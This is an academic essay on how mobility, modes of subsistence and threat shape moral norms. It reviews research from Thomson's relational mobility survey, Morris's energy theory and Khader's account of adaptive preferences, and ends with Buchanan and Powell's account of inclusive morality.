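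The Kenyan research is convincing about where people think their duties end, but its explanation, competition between groups, is still an inference. The evidence linking threat to strict norms is weaker, since it comes from 33 nations whose histories are intertwined. The parasite-stress hypothesis has the least support, because its main correlations may reflect shared ancestry or bad government. Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell's theory that cues of threat make people's morality more exclusive therefore has better support for war than for disease.

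On present evidence, a theorist choosing baseline conditions has little reason to worry about how much disease there was where people grew up, but more reason to consider war. If the Georgian results are right, a procedure that assumed peaceful childhoods would start from people who discriminate less against strangers but also care less about equality among their classmates. The theorist also cannot count on better information to undo the effects of war. The Turkish veterans knew that the family in Hakkari was in need, and those who had served in the conflict zone still gave it less.

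## Mobility: how easily people can leave

The Hadza deal with a stingy campmate mainly by moving away, and few of them will pay to punish one. People who can't leave have to deal with bad behavior in some other way. How easily people can leave may therefore affect how much they punish, whom they trust and how loyal they are to their group.

Psychologists study both residential mobility, which is how often people change where they live, and relational mobility, which is how easily people in a society can form new relationships and leave old ones. The two tend to go together, but *Relational mobility predicts social behaviors in 39 countries* (Thomson, Yuki and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of a naval officer to show how they can differ. The navy can transfer the officer to another city at any time. A friend has no reason to work harder at the friendship, because that won't affect the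 transfer. If the officer were free to choose, the extra effort might persuade them to stay.

People who can easily replace their partners have to compete for good ones, so a reputation for generosity is valuable. They also have to risk trusting strangers. Where relationships are fixed, a quarrel with a neighbour can last for decades, and the group's disapproval hurts more because there is no other group to join. In-Mind's *How to win (and lose) friendships across cultures* explains that people in such places have less need to trust strangers, since members of their own group watch each other and rarely get away with cheating.

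Moving house matters mainly because it shortens relationships. According to *Socio-Ecological Hypothesis of Reconciliation*, people in places where few residents move expect to deal with the same individuals for a long time. They therefore have more to gain from improving the neighbourhood and disciplining people who take advantage of it.

### Choosing friends in 39 countries

Thomson and colleagues recruited 16,939 people in 39 countries and regions through Facebook advertisements. The respondents were unpaid, and 86% were women. They rated 12 statements about the people around them, such as "It is easy for them to meet new people". The statements were about other people so that a sociable respondent's own popularity would not distort the answers.

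Mexico and Puerto Rico scored highest on relational mobility, and Japan scored lowest, just below Malaysia. Scores were generally high in the Americas and western Europe, and low in East Asia, South Asia, the Middle East and North Africa. The table shows how the national scores correlated with other measures.

| Measure | Correlation with relational mobility | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cereal land used for rice | −0.48 | 35 |
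| Share of land used for pasture | 0.52 | 37 |
| Index of historical and ecological threats | −0.54 | 34 |
| Looseness of social norms | 0.65 | 23 |
| Trust in strangers | 0.36 | 32 |
| Agreement that most people can be trusted | 0.11 | 33 |

Thomson and colleagues explain the first two correlations by the demands of farming. Rice farmers have to coordinate irrigation and exchange labour with the same neighbours year after year, while herders move often and can form and break relationships more easily. The threat index combines seven indicators, including territorial conflict, disease, disasters and population density in 1500. They argue that people in danger stick more closely to their own group and become less open to newcomers.

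The survey also supports the idea that people work harder to keep friends who could leave. Relational mobility explained about half of the variation between countries in how much people confided in their closest friend, and about a quarter of the variation in how much they helped that friend. It explained almost none of the variation in how much they helped a romantic partner.

The evidence about trust is less consistent. The last correlation in the table is not statistically significant, although it rises to 0.43 without Latin America and Hungary. All these findings are correlations between nations, which are not independent cases. Thomson and colleagues got similar results when they grouped countries by region, but they acknowledge that their analyses cannot establish causes. The measure also depends on people's impressions. *Does relational mobility vary across national regions?* notes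 that nobody had yet measured relational mobility from archives or direct observation.

Claessens and Kyritsis (2022), in *Partner choice does not predict prosociality across countries*, tested whether people are more prosocial in countries with more relational mobility. Before seeing the results, they predicted that relational mobility would go with more altruism, trust, reciprocity and collective action, and with stricter judgements of cheating. They linked each country's relational mobility score to two large surveys, covering 27 and 32 countries, and controlled for threats, farming and the non-independence of nations.

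Most of these predictions failed. People in more relationally mobile countries were more altruistic and more trusting of people from other religions, but relational mobility had no positive link with reciprocity, collective action or moral judgements. In the first survey, they were less likely to assume that others have good intentions, after controls. Over half the countries in that survey were in western Europe or North America, which left little variation to study, so a real effect could have gone undetected. Still, there is little support for a general claim that freedom to choose partners makes nations more prosocial. In some theoretical models, this freedom makes people less prosocial when partners are too easy to replace, because a cheat can always find someone new to exploit.

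### Loyalty in stable communities

Research on residential mobility compares smaller places. *The Socioecological Model of Procommunity Action* (Oishi, Rothman and colleagues, 2007) found that residents of stable communities were more likely to buy a "critical habitat" licence plate, which supports conservation in their home state. This could be a behavioural response, since someone who expects to stay will benefit from the conservation for longer and so has more reason to pay for it, even without caring more about other residents.

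Oishi and colleagues also studied loyalty, using attendance at baseball games. They measured how much home attendance depended on the team's record, counting fans as more loyal if they kept coming when the team lost. Average attendance would have been a poor measure because it also depends on a city's size and on how much its people like baseball. Attendance depended less on winning in stable cities than in mobile ones. However, newcomers who skip games may still support the team back home.

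The third study tested by experiment whether stability itself makes people more helpful to their group, and found that it does. This makes it less likely that the other two results arose only because public-spirited people tend not to move away. But a stable group in an experiment is a poor model of a town where people expect to live into old age.

### The Roos model of punishment

Bystanders who punish pay a cost for a wrong that someone else suffered, so it is puzzling that the habit ever spreads. In 2014 Patrick Roos, Michele Gelfand, Dana Nau and Ryan Carr proposed an explanation based on strong ties and low mobility. They tested it in a computer simulation, which De, Nau and Gelfand (2016) describe in *Using Game Theory to Study the Evolution of Cultural Norms*. It works as follows:

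1. A thousand simulated players occupy positions in a network and interact only with their neighbours. A player with *d* neighbours has a tie of strength 1/*d* to each, so fewer neighbours means stronger ties.
2. Pairs of players play a public goods game in which each can contribute 1 unit to the pot.
3. A third player sees what each of them did, and can pay 1 unit to take away 3.
4. Every player has a strategy for contributing and a strategy for punishing. Some always contribute, some never do, and opportunists check which of their neighbours punish and do whatever pays best. As punishers, players may target free-riders, contributors, everyone or no one.
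5. Players then compare their earnings with a random neighbour's and may copy that neighbour's strategy. Occasionally they try a strategy at random.
6. At the start of each generation, each player has a probability *m* of swapping places with a random member of the population. This probability is the model's measure of residential mobility.

Player *i* copies neighbour *j* with this probability, where π stands for earnings:

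Pr(copy) = 1 / (1 + e^(0.5(π_i − π_j)))

If both earned the same, the probability is 50%. If the neighbour earned 2 units more, it is about 73%.

An example shows why strong ties help. Suppose two players can each put 1 into a pot, which grows by half and is then split equally. If both contribute, each gains 0.5, and if neither does, each gains nothing. If only one contributes, that player loses 0.25 and the other gains 0.75. Free-riding therefore earns a player 0.25 more than contributing, whatever the other player does, unless someone punishes it.

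Now suppose that one of an opportunist's neighbours punishes free-riders, and that the observer is a neighbour chosen at random. With four neighbours, the chance of punishment is 1 in 4 and the expected penalty is 0.75, so the opportunist contributes. With twenty, the chance falls to 1 in 20 and the expected penalty to 0.15, so the opportunist free-rides.

A punisher in a small circle soon has neighbours who contribute. It then earns more from its games and seldom loses earnings by punishing, because few free-riders are left. Its neighbours tend to copy it, and the cluster grows. A neighbour who contributes but never punishes gets some of the same benefits without those losses, but it gives the other players around it no reason to contribute.

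High mobility breaks up these clusters. A punisher that swaps places leaves behind the neighbours it had already punished and may end up among free-riders, where it has to start punishing again at a loss to itself. In the simulations, punishment of free-riders became established only when ties were strong and mobility was low.

*Crime and punishment* (University of Maryland Institute for Systems Research) illustrates the prediction with a shopper who sees someone pocket a pair of gloves. The shopper may be more likely to tell the manager in a local shop whose owners they know than in a shop in a city far from home.

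De and colleagues call the punishment that spreads in this model ultimately non-altruistic, since punishers gain from the cooperation they bring about. The simulated players have strategies but no motives, so this doesn't show that real punishers are calculating. People could learn sincere outrage from successful neighbours just as they could learn a tactic.

The model shows how punishment could spread, but not that it spread this way among humans. It assumes that everyone knows which neighbours punish, and that people move at random, like the naval officer. *Individual mobility promotes punishment in evolutionary public goods games* (Cong, Zhao and colleagues, 2017) instead models punishers who choose between leaving and staying to punish. When punishers lost a lot by punishing, a moderate tendency to move helped them survive.

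The evidence from people is mixed. *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection* found that people who thought others could easily find new partners paid less to punish those who cheated them. This fits the idea that people punish less where partners can leave, but the punishers were victims, not bystanders. In the cross-cultural games, bystanders punished more if they came from larger communities, where one might expect weaker ties.

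### Mobility and outsiders

Strong ties and low mobility can also encourage hostility to outsiders. De and colleagues describe a second simulation, in which players belonged to visible groups and could base their behaviour on a neighbour's group or on how that neighbour had treated them. When few players moved, groups clustered together, and players did well by helping their own group and exploiting others. When many moved, they met outsiders more often and did better by judging each neighbour individually.

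*Free mobility across group boundaries promotes intergroup cooperation* reports similar results from an experiment with human players. Researchers varied whether players could or had to move between groups, then let players reward each other. Players who could move freely had 78% lower odds of rewarding someone for cooperating only within the group than players whose movement was restricted, and players who had to move had 82% lower odds. Cooperation between groups was also more common in both conditions. Since forced movement had much the same effect as free movement, the cause may be contact with other groups rather than the freedom to choose partners.

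A theorist who assumed a stable upbringing might therefore start from people who are more loyal and more willing to defend local norms, but also more parochial. This trade-off is only a possibility, because the evidence for it comes mostly from simulations and short experiments.

### The Hadza change camps but cooperate

Hadza camps provide a test outside the laboratory. *Status does not predict stress among Hadza hunter-gatherer men* reports that the Hadza change camps about six times a year on average. If cooperation depended on stable neighbourhoods, this much movement should mix generous and selfish people until the camps were much alike.

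*Hunter-Gatherers Maintain Assortativity in Cooperation despite High Levels of Residential Change* (Smith, Larroucau and colleagues, 2018) found that hunter-gatherers continue to live with people who cooperate about as much as they do, even though they often change camps. The study used a public goods game with 383 people in 56 camps, in four years between 2010 and 2016. In every year, contributions differed a lot between camps and little within them. Apicella, Marlowe and colleagues had found the same pattern earlier, but data from a single visit could not show how it arose.

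People seem to adjust to the camp they are in, so cooperation can cluster even though the members keep changing. Smith and colleagues had data from at least two years for 137 people, and the best predictor of a person's contribution was the average contribution of their current campmates. They found little evidence that the same people were generous year after year, or that people who contributed similar amounts were more likely to live together later. We would expect both if cooperation clustered because generous people seek each other out.

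The study is observational, since nobody assigned people to camps. Campmates also share recent hunting luck and quarrels, which could make them behave alike even if they don't influence each other. The study doesn't entirely rule out partner choice either, and the research on Hadza men's stress cites later work in which a preference for generous people did affect who lived where. Stable camp membership may also matter for particular kinds of cooperation. *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation* found more reciprocal sharing among the Agta, foragers in the Philippines, in camps whose membership changed less.

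If the Hadza do adjust to their campmates, then a person's stable disposition may be a rule such as "give about as much as the others give". A woman following this rule might contribute three-quarters of her stake in one camp and a quarter in the next. Neither amount is more truly hers, and we can't work out what she would give from her rule alone, without specifying her campmates. Idealizing the campmates too would not necessarily determine the amount, because if they all follow the same rule, a camp where everyone gives a lot and a camp where everyone gives little could both be stable.

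## History: foraging, farming and industrial values

A Hadza camp can deal with a stingy member by moving away, but farmers who move lose their fields. The archaeologist and historian Ian Morris bases a theory of moral history on such differences in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015). As a student on a dig in northern Greece in 1982, he saw an old villager, Mr. George, ride past on a donkey while his wife walked beside him carrying a heavy sack. When another student asked why she wasn't riding, Mr. George answered that she didn't have a donkey.

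Morris thinks Mr. George held the values of farmers, while the shocked students held those of people who live on coal, oil and gas. He argues that how a society gets its energy determines how it can organize itself, and that its organization determines the values its members come to hold.

### Three ways of getting energy

Energy capture is all the energy people take from their surroundings, in food, animal feed, fuel and raw materials. Morris had already used it as one of four measures of social development in *The Measure of Civilization* (2013). The figure for foragers is the easiest to reconstruct. A person has to eat about 2,000 kilocalories a day, cooking roughly doubles the energy used, and clothes, tools and shelter bring the total to about 5,000. Nobody recorded how much fuel ancient farmers burned, so historians infer it from physical remains and from better-documented peoples.

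The philosopher John Danaher summarizes Morris's figures and the attitudes that go with them for IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies.

| | Foragers | Farmers | Fossil-fuel users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kilocalories per person per day | about 5,000 | up to about 30,000 | over 230,000 in the West by the 1970s |
| Political hierarchy | reject it | approve of it | reject it |
| Inequality of wealth | reject it | approve of it | tolerate some |
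| Male dominance | accept a mild form | approve of a strict form | reject it |
| Violence | accept it in some disputes | mostly leave it to rulers | reject it |

The energy figures are rough. *Review Foragers Farmers and Fossil Fuels*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates about 120,000 kilocalories for rich countries, to within a factor of two, so 230,000 is near the top of that range.

The attitudes of foragers and peasants are harder to establish. Ancient foragers left bones and tools but no writing, and modern foragers may not be typical of them, because they live on land that farmers did not want. Few peasants could write, and even in classical Athens only about one person in ten could read. Morris therefore bases much of his account of what peasants thought on the work of anthropologists who visited villages in the twentieth century. He calls his three categories ideal types and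 admits that each has exceptions.

Some of his evidence also concerns behaviour more than values. The chance of dying by violence was perhaps 10% among foragers and 5% in farming societies, and it is 0.7% today. But people may kill less because the police will catch them, just as the diplomats in New York parked legally once the city could take their license plates. Similarly, the average Gini coefficient is 0.25 for foragers and 0.48 for farmers, on a scale where 0 means everyone owns the same amount and 1 means one person owns everything. But people who have to carry everything they own will be fairly equal whether or not they care about equality.

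The evidence about what people approve of is more convincing. Foragers mock, criticize and sometimes exile anyone who tries to take charge. Peasants told anthropologists that knowing one's place was part of being a good person. Peasants who rebelled usually wanted a better king and rarely questioned whether there should be a king.

### How energy is supposed to select values

Morris thinks these values arose by trial and error, without anyone choosing them to suit the energy supply. In his account, a new source of energy lets more people live closer together, and larger populations need new forms of organization. People try out different rules, and the societies whose rules work best grow, conquer their neighbours or get copied. In *The Evolution of Value Systems*, the economist Alberto Bisin (2017) points out that Morris also describes selection within societies, through "billions of little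 cultural competitions" in which individuals decide what is right.

Farming probably made most people's lives worse. It may have spread anyway because fields destroyed the habitat of wild plants and game, which left nearby foragers with less to eat. Farmers also had more children, and their larger societies could overwhelm smaller ones.

Forced labour shows how the theory applies to a particular norm. In most farming societies, anyone with enough land to feed a family preferred working it to working for someone else. Rulers who wanted to build a pyramid could not hire enough people, so they used force. Factories later offered wages high enough to attract millions of free workers. Factory owners also needed customers, and slaves and serfs could rarely afford to buy anything.

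Morris explains male dominance in a similar way. Ploughing and irrigation favoured upper-body strength, while women had more children and spent more time preparing food. Syrian skeletons from around 7000 BCE suggest that both sexes carried heavy loads, but only the women had arthritis from kneeling, probably to grind grain. Machines, contraception and office work later removed most of the reasons for this division of labour.

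Morris concludes that forced labour and patriarchy were "functionally necessary" in farming societies that captured more than about 10,000 kilocalories per person per day. Ranalli objects in *Fueling Value Change* (2016) that many farming societies managed without slavery. He adds that if extra workers produced little, as Morris supposes, landowners should have wanted fewer of them. Ranalli thinks slavery is essentially about power, and that an economic explanation misses this.

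Morris summarizes the theory as "Each age gets the thought it needs." He infers that philosophers who look for one perfect system of values are probably wasting their time. He also expects our own values to stop being useful fairly soon, after which people will abandon them.

### Korsgaard's distinction

The book includes replies by four critics, and the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's is the most important for ethics. In *Eternal Values, Evolving Values, and the Value of the Self*, she distinguishes positive values, which a society actually holds, from real moral values, which people ought to hold. People in Mr. George's village may have held the positive value that a wife should walk while her husband rides. Evidence that villages with this rule prospered can't show whether it was also a real moral value.

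Morris replies that the distinction is meaningless. He recognizes only biological values, which evolution gave to all humans, and the forms these take in particular societies. For example, fairness might be a biological value, which farmers would express by giving people what their rank entitles them to.

This leaves Morris without a good way to describe some ordinary moral questions. He says that values can be useful or out of date, presumably meaning useful for a society's success. But someone can understand how slavery helped Rome succeed and still ask whether Rome should have had slaves. Morris can answer that anyone who asks this is applying industrial-age standards. That may be true, but it only explains where the standards came from. A shopkeeper's daughter may learn arithmetic because shops need it, and her sums can still be right. Korsgaard and Morris disagree about whether moral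 judgements can be right in any such sense.

Ranalli finds the same gap in Morris's use of John Rawls. Rawls asked what kind of society people would choose if they did not know their own place in it. Morris argues that they would choose equality in an industrial society but hierarchy in a farming one. Ranalli replies that Morris has confused the society most likely to survive with the one people would want to live in. Rome lasted for centuries, but that did little for its slaves. Someone who had to live in a farming society might prefer to live among the Essenes, an egalitarian Jewish sect.

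One version of Morris's argument avoids this objection. If every egalitarian farming society soon starved or fell to its neighbours, people choosing behind Rawls's veil might accept a king as the lesser evil. But then farmers and factory workers could share the same values and differ only in their options. The historical change would be a behavioural response to those options, which is much less of a problem for someone who wants to know what people would value under ideal conditions.

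Theories of idealized preferences fall between Morris and Korsgaard. They allow a whole society to be wrong about what is valuable, but they derive the correct answer from what its members would want after some improvement. Mr. George might give up the donkey if he knew exactly how carrying the sack felt to his wife. But he might know this and still think it was her place to carry it. In that case, the theory needs either a stronger procedure or a reason to start from someone with another upbringing.

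Korsgaard also suggests that the farming age was an aberration. Foragers and fossil-fuel users are closer to each other in their attitudes to hierarchy than either is to farmers, which might mean that people return to equality when nothing prevents them. Morris can explain the resemblance differently. Foragers can leave a bully, and industrial workers can often leave a bad employer, so hierarchy is harder to maintain in both cases. The resemblance alone doesn't show which explanation is right, and farming values dominated for about 10,000 years.

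The classicist Richard Seaford accuses Morris of reading modern capitalism into the past by assuming that competition and efficiency drive all cultural change. Pitetti (2017), in *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, reports that Morris dismisses this charge. Seaford also objects that the theory ignores how people use values to overthrow the social order. The idea that all people are equal before God did not suit the rulers of farming societies, and a theory in which values support existing institutions has trouble explaining why it appealed to farmers.

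The novelist Margaret Atwood asks about horse-riding herders, who may have been the first people to wage war on a large scale. Morris admits he left herders out. Ranalli considers this a serious omission, because herders conquered many farming societies and became their ruling class. Such a society could have two sets of values, with the warriors much fonder of hierarchy and violence than the peasants.

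### Does energy really come first?

One of Morris's simple statistical tests compares how secular a country's values are with how much of its economy lies outside farming. The correlation is positive, but R² is only 0.24, so the size of the non-farming economy accounts for about a quarter of the variation in values between countries. Bisin notes that most of the pattern comes from a few less industrialized countries with traditional values. Among industrial countries, values range from very traditional to very secular.

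The correlation would also exist if values had shaped the economy. A culture that admires hard work, saving and invention may industrialize sooner, and some historians think this helped England industrialize first. Bisin suspects that values and institutions developed together. He makes the same point about early farming. Villages, ranks and religious beliefs seem to have spread along with the crops, whereas Morris's theory appears to require that farming came first.

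Even if material conditions shape values, the amount of energy may be the wrong one to measure. Morris attributes the unusually egalitarian values of classical Athens and medieval Venice, for their time, to the extra energy they gained through trade. Ranalli thinks a simpler explanation is that merchants need law, mobility and room for initiative. The LessWrong essay similarly suggests replacing "energy" in many of Morris's claims with the institutions that make high energy use possible.

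Three research projects test narrower versions of the claim that how people make a living shapes their morals. None measures energy, and some separate cause from coincidence much better than others.

### Rice and wheat

Rice farmers depend on their neighbours for irrigation and labour, while wheat farmers can work more independently. The psychologist Thomas Talhelm argues that this is why people in rice-growing southern China are more collectivistic, or put more weight on their ties to others, than people in the wheat-growing north. But the two regions also differ in climate and history, so a simple comparison between them is weak evidence that farming caused the difference.

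*People quasi-randomly assigned to farm rice are more collectivistic* (Talhelm and Dong, 2024) uses a much better comparison. The Chinese government had assigned people almost at random to two state farms that were nearly identical, except that one grew rice and the other wheat. The farms started in the 1950s, according to Springer Nature Communities' *What happened when China randomly assigned people to farm rice or wheat*, so any difference must have developed within a single lifetime.

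The researchers used three tasks. In the first, the farmers drew circles for themselves and their friends, and a relatively large circle for oneself counted as a sign of individualism. The second tested loyalty to friends by asking the farmers to imagine a business deal in which a friend lied and cost them money. In the third, they chose which two of three things belong together, such as a train, a bus and tracks. Pairing the train with the tracks counted as thinking about relationships, and pairing it with the bus counted as thinking about categories.

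The rice farmers were less individualistic, more loyal to friends and more inclined to think about relationships. Rice News Today reports that they chose the relational pair 90% of the time, compared with 60% for American students in a similar test. The gap exaggerates the effect of rice because the students also differed in age, schooling and nationality, so the nearby wheat farmers are a better comparison.

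This is the best evidence of the three that work itself changes people, because the farmers did not choose their crop. However, the study compared only two farms, just as the Namibian herding study compared only two areas, so any other difference between them could have produced the result. Many farmers also struggled with tests designed for students, so the statistical results are less certain. Only the business deal bears much on moral dispositions, because the size of the circle someone draws is very indirect evidence of how they treat other people.

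The result supports Morris's idea that the way people produce food shapes how they think. But both crops belong to his farming stage, so his category of "farming values" may combine moral outlooks that differ in important ways.

### Herding and revenge

Herders are more vulnerable to theft than crop farmers, because a thief can drive away a family's whole herd in one night. Where no police will recover the animals, a reputation for violent revenge may be a herder's best protection. Psychologists use the term "culture of honour" for the resulting moral code, which requires a person to answer every insult or theft.

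Cao, Enke and colleagues tested this idea around the world in *Herding, Warfare, and a Culture of Honor* (2021). They combined folklore, data on modern conflicts and surveys from many countries with ethnographic records of how much different peoples traditionally depended on herding. Descendants of herders experience more frequent and more severe conflict today, and say they are more willing to take revenge and punish others.

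A revised version, *Herding, Armed Conflict, and a Culture of Honor*, adds that herders' conflicts are more likely to involve retaliation. This matters because herders tend to live on dry land far from the capital, where poverty, drought or weak government might cause fighting anyway. Those conditions would explain why herders fight more better than they would explain why herders focus on revenge. The folklore helps for the same reason, since stories about vengeance suggest that people valued it as well as practised it.

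But these peoples were not randomly assigned to herding. Neighbouring herders may also have copied their codes from each other, so Galton's objection applies. Where the police are still weak, a willingness to take revenge may protect people now, whatever their ancestors did. To show that the norm has outlasted its cause, researchers would need to find it among herders' descendants who have no animals to protect and can rely on the police.

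### Cousins, the Church and strangers

In many farming societies, people married cousins, lived with their extended family and owed most of their loyalty to a clan. From the early Middle Ages, the Western Church banned marriages between relatives, eventually including distant ones. In *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation*, Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues (2019) argue that these bans broke up Europe's clans and gradually made people more individualistic and more trusting of strangers.

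They measured how long each population had lived under the Western Church and how intensive its kinship ties were. Populations with longer exposure tended to have weaker ties, and those with weaker ties tended to trust strangers more and conform less. The researchers found similar patterns among regions within Europe and among the grown children of immigrants. The comparison of immigrants' children is the most useful one here because they grew up in the same country, under the same laws, but their attitudes still varied with the kinship traditions their parents came from.

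The economist Benjamin Enke reached a similar conclusion in 2019 with a different measure. He used ethnographic records to score how tightly traditional societies bound people to an extended family or clan. People descended from the more tightly bound societies trusted those close to them much more than strangers, and thought about morality more in terms of loyalty than of rules that apply to everyone.

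The unpaid parking tickets fit this pattern too. *Mapping the end of incest and dawn of individualism* (2019), a Harvard University report on research by Schulz and colleagues, says that diplomats from countries with more cousin marriage were more likely to get a ticket and less likely to pay it. But Fisman and Miguel used the same tickets as evidence for corruption, and poor or badly governed countries may have more of both corruption and cousin marriage, so the tickets alone can't show which matters.

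The main weakness is that the Church did not spread at random. Its influence lasted longest in parts of Europe that also had towns, trade and strong kings, any of which could have encouraged people to deal with strangers. Places where clans were already weak may also have accepted the bans more readily. The comparison within Europe rules out some of these alternatives, but not all.

If Schulz and colleagues are right, a religious rule changed people's values centuries before the steam engine, while most of them were still farmers. That would be a problem for Morris. The change may even have helped to cause industrialization, by making it easier for strangers to do business. Schulz and colleagues don't claim that weaker family ties are better, and they point out that close families provide a financial safety net.

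### Norms that outlast their conditions

Evidence from the children of immigrants and the descendants of herders suggests that values can persist in surroundings that did not produce them. Bisin gives the example of Italy, where regions that had independent city-states in the Middle Ages still have a stronger civic culture centuries after those states disappeared.

Bisin and the economist Thierry Verdier have modelled how parents pass on values. A simplified version shows why the differences can last. Suppose that two valleys used to live by herding and farming respectively, and that both now live by the same factory work. In the first valley, 80% of adults believe that an insult demands revenge, and in the second, 20% do. Each child has a 50% chance of adopting a parent's view and otherwise copies a random adult. In the first valley, a believer's child then becomes a believer with probability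 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, and anyone else's child with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The share of believers in the next generation is:

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80

Nothing changes, and the same calculation for the second valley gives 20% again. The two valleys have identical surroundings but keep different values indefinitely.

In reality, factory work might slowly discourage revenge. If a tenth of believers gave up the belief each generation, 28% of people in the first valley and 7% in the second would still hold it after ten generations, or about 250 years. Morris could accept this, because selection would eventually make the valleys' values converge. But a theorist who examined them before then would find a large difference that their present way of life could not explain.

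Not all norms last this long. The Chinese farmers, for example, seem to have changed within decades. One possible reason is that a rice farmer has to cooperate over water every season, while a city dweller can believe in avenging insults for years without anyone testing the belief. If so, norms should last longest where they burden their holders least. This is a guess, though, and the three projects measured different things in different ways.

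The persistence of values across generations makes the baseline conditions harder to specify. In the formula for a reaction norm, d = f(g, e), *e* is naturally read as the conditions in which a person grew up. These include what her parents taught her, which may depend on how her great-grandparents lived. For example, a lawyer who grew up in a safe city and has never owned an animal might still think her brother was right to hit a man who insulted their family. This belief may have begun as a way to protect cattle, though nothing in her own surroundings suggests that.

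Assuming only that everyone had a secure childhood would not change the starting point for someone who already had one. The theorist would also have to specify which norms the people around that person held. Those people learned their norms from others, so the theorist has to decide how far back to go. One proposal is to start with our foraging ancestors.

Learning where her belief came from might well make the lawyer reconsider it. But if Morris is right, her colleagues' belief in equality has the same kind of origin, because it spread by suiting industrial societies. Ranalli argues that a society running on nuclear or renewable power could keep its low tolerance of hierarchy. Even in that society, a rule that discards norms once their original conditions have passed would discard equality, unless the theorist can defend equality on grounds other than its usefulness to an economy built on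 coal and oil.

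## Giving priority to secure conditions: adaptive preferences and inclusive morality

The lawyer's belief in avenging insults originated among people who kept cattle, in conditions that have since passed, but most beliefs have a similar history. A theorist might discount only the attitudes that people formed in bad conditions, such as hunger, oppression or danger, instead of discarding every attitude with such a history. Writers on adaptive preferences apply this idea to what deprived people want for themselves. Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell's theory of moral progress gives a reason to apply it to how people treat outsiders.

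### People who want little

The political theorist Jon Elster introduced the term "adaptive preference" with the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He considered such preferences irrational because people form them without noticing. This objection wouldn't apply to someone who deliberately trained herself to want less, since she would know why her wants had changed.

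The economist Amartya Sen saw a problem with measuring how well people's lives are going by how satisfied they are. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* quotes his remark that what seems feasible affects "what we dare to desire and what we are pained not to get". A person who is hungry, ill and homeless may be fairly happy after learning to "take pleasure in small mercies". Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum therefore look at what people are able to do and be, such as whether they can stay healthy. Nussbaum argues that people are entitled to certain central capabilities even if they don't miss them.

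A theory of idealized preferences can give the hungry person better information, but that may not be enough. She may know exactly what a full stomach feels like and still think that it is not for people like her. (The philosopher Richard Brandt had a similar worry about desires caused by early deprivation.)

### Khader's definition

The philosopher Serene Khader rejects Elster's view that adaptive preferences are irrational or unconscious. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review of her 2011 book, she counts a preference as adaptive if it meets three conditions:

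1. It is inconsistent with basic flourishing.
2. The person formed it in conditions that do not favour basic flourishing.
3. We believe the person might change it after examining it critically and experiencing better conditions.

Khader avoids saying that the bad conditions caused the preference, because she doesn't want to portray people as mere victims of their surroundings.

Suppose a household cooks ten cups of rice a day. The father and two sons eat three cups each, and the mother, Rina, eats one. She is losing weight, but she tells an aid worker that this is how she wants it. Khader describes several ways in which the aid worker could misunderstand her:

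- Rina might want more but expect her husband to hit her if she takes it. She is then making the best of a bad situation, and her answer doesn't reveal what she would choose if she were safe.
- She might be giving up food so that her sons are strong enough to earn the family's income. She wants to eat properly, but she can't have both. Khader's own example of such a trade-off is a woman who risks catching HIV from her husband because refusing him could cost her his income and her physical safety.
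- She might be keeping a religious fast that does her little harm, and the aid worker might mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation.

In the first two cases, Rina's small portion is a behavioural response to her circumstances. It would reflect an adaptive preference if she thought women deserve less food. She would then take one cup even if the harvest doubled and her husband let her divide the food. Khader's third condition would also hold if a few months of eating properly and talking with other women might change her mind.

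Unlike an idealization procedure that only adds information, this third condition asks what Rina would want after living in other surroundings, which means changing *e* in the reaction norm, d = f(g, e). Khader's definition therefore requires a judgement about which surroundings are better.

### Insulting the deprived

It can be insulting to tell a hungry woman that she doesn't really know what she wants, and some theories imply more or less that. *Adaptive Preferences*, a survey of lay opinions about a woman who endures domestic violence, describes one class of theories in which women who accept abuse are irrational, lack autonomy or are not acting in line with their identity. In other theories, accepting abuse can be a sound response when the alternatives are worse.

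Khader agrees that it is wrong to treat people like Rina as lacking autonomy. She also thinks that when people fail to want what is good for them, they usually do so only in some respects. Rina might accept one cup of rice and still hide money to pay for her daughter's schooling. An aid worker who noticed this could build on it instead of assuming that Rina has no sense of what she is owed. Khader wants outsiders to treat people as agents making reasonable choices among limited options, and to work out with them what should change.

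The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews is not convinced by Khader's argument about autonomy. Khader rejects the autonomy view partly for moral and practical reasons, such as that it encourages people to abandon their cultures. But Rina might lack autonomy even if it would be disrespectful to tell her so. The reviewer also asks why we should call a preference adaptive when someone is only making a rational choice in bad conditions, since nothing is wrong with the preference itself.

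Khader (2009), in *Adaptive Preferences and Procedural Autonomy*, acknowledges that calling adaptive preferences non-autonomous has the advantage of promising a way to identify them without deciding what a good life is. But she argues that this approach fails because it picks out the wrong preferences and gives public institutions poor guidance. She suggests that identifying adaptive preferences "requires a theory of the good".

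A second objection is that outsiders will impose their own idea of a good life. Khader replies that her idea of flourishing is vague and minimal enough to be acceptable across cultures, and that outsiders should fill in the details by deliberating with the people concerned. This is a good reply when someone is slowly starving, but it is less helpful when people disagree about what flourishing requires, such as whether a woman can flourish while obeying her husband. Khader admits that people who would still reject flourishing after deliberation are difficult cases for her theory.

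Experience can lead people to want more or less than they did before. Suppose a banker's daughter spends three years in a monastery and comes home wanting far less. Khader would not conclude that her earlier desire for comfort was adaptive, because comfort is compatible with basic flourishing. The fact that a preference would change in other conditions is therefore not enough to show that bad conditions produced it, and we need a theory of flourishing to judge whether they did.

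### Water fleas and outsiders

Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), use the water flea, which Woltereck also studied, to explain why people exclude outsiders. Some water fleas grow spines and helmets, but only if they develop in water with chemical traces of predators. The armour slows them down and uses energy, so they do better without it where there are no predators. Biologists call such a trait adaptively plastic, meaning the organism has evolved to develop it only where it is likely to be useful.

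Buchanan and Powell think that exclusive morality, which reserves sympathy and trust for one's own group, is like this armour. Inclusive morality, as they define it, recognizes the basic moral status of all people and gives some weight to animals. In their theory, people become more exclusive if they grow up with signs that outsiders are dangerous, including violence, competition for scarce resources, infectious disease, and beliefs or practices that threaten to break up the group.

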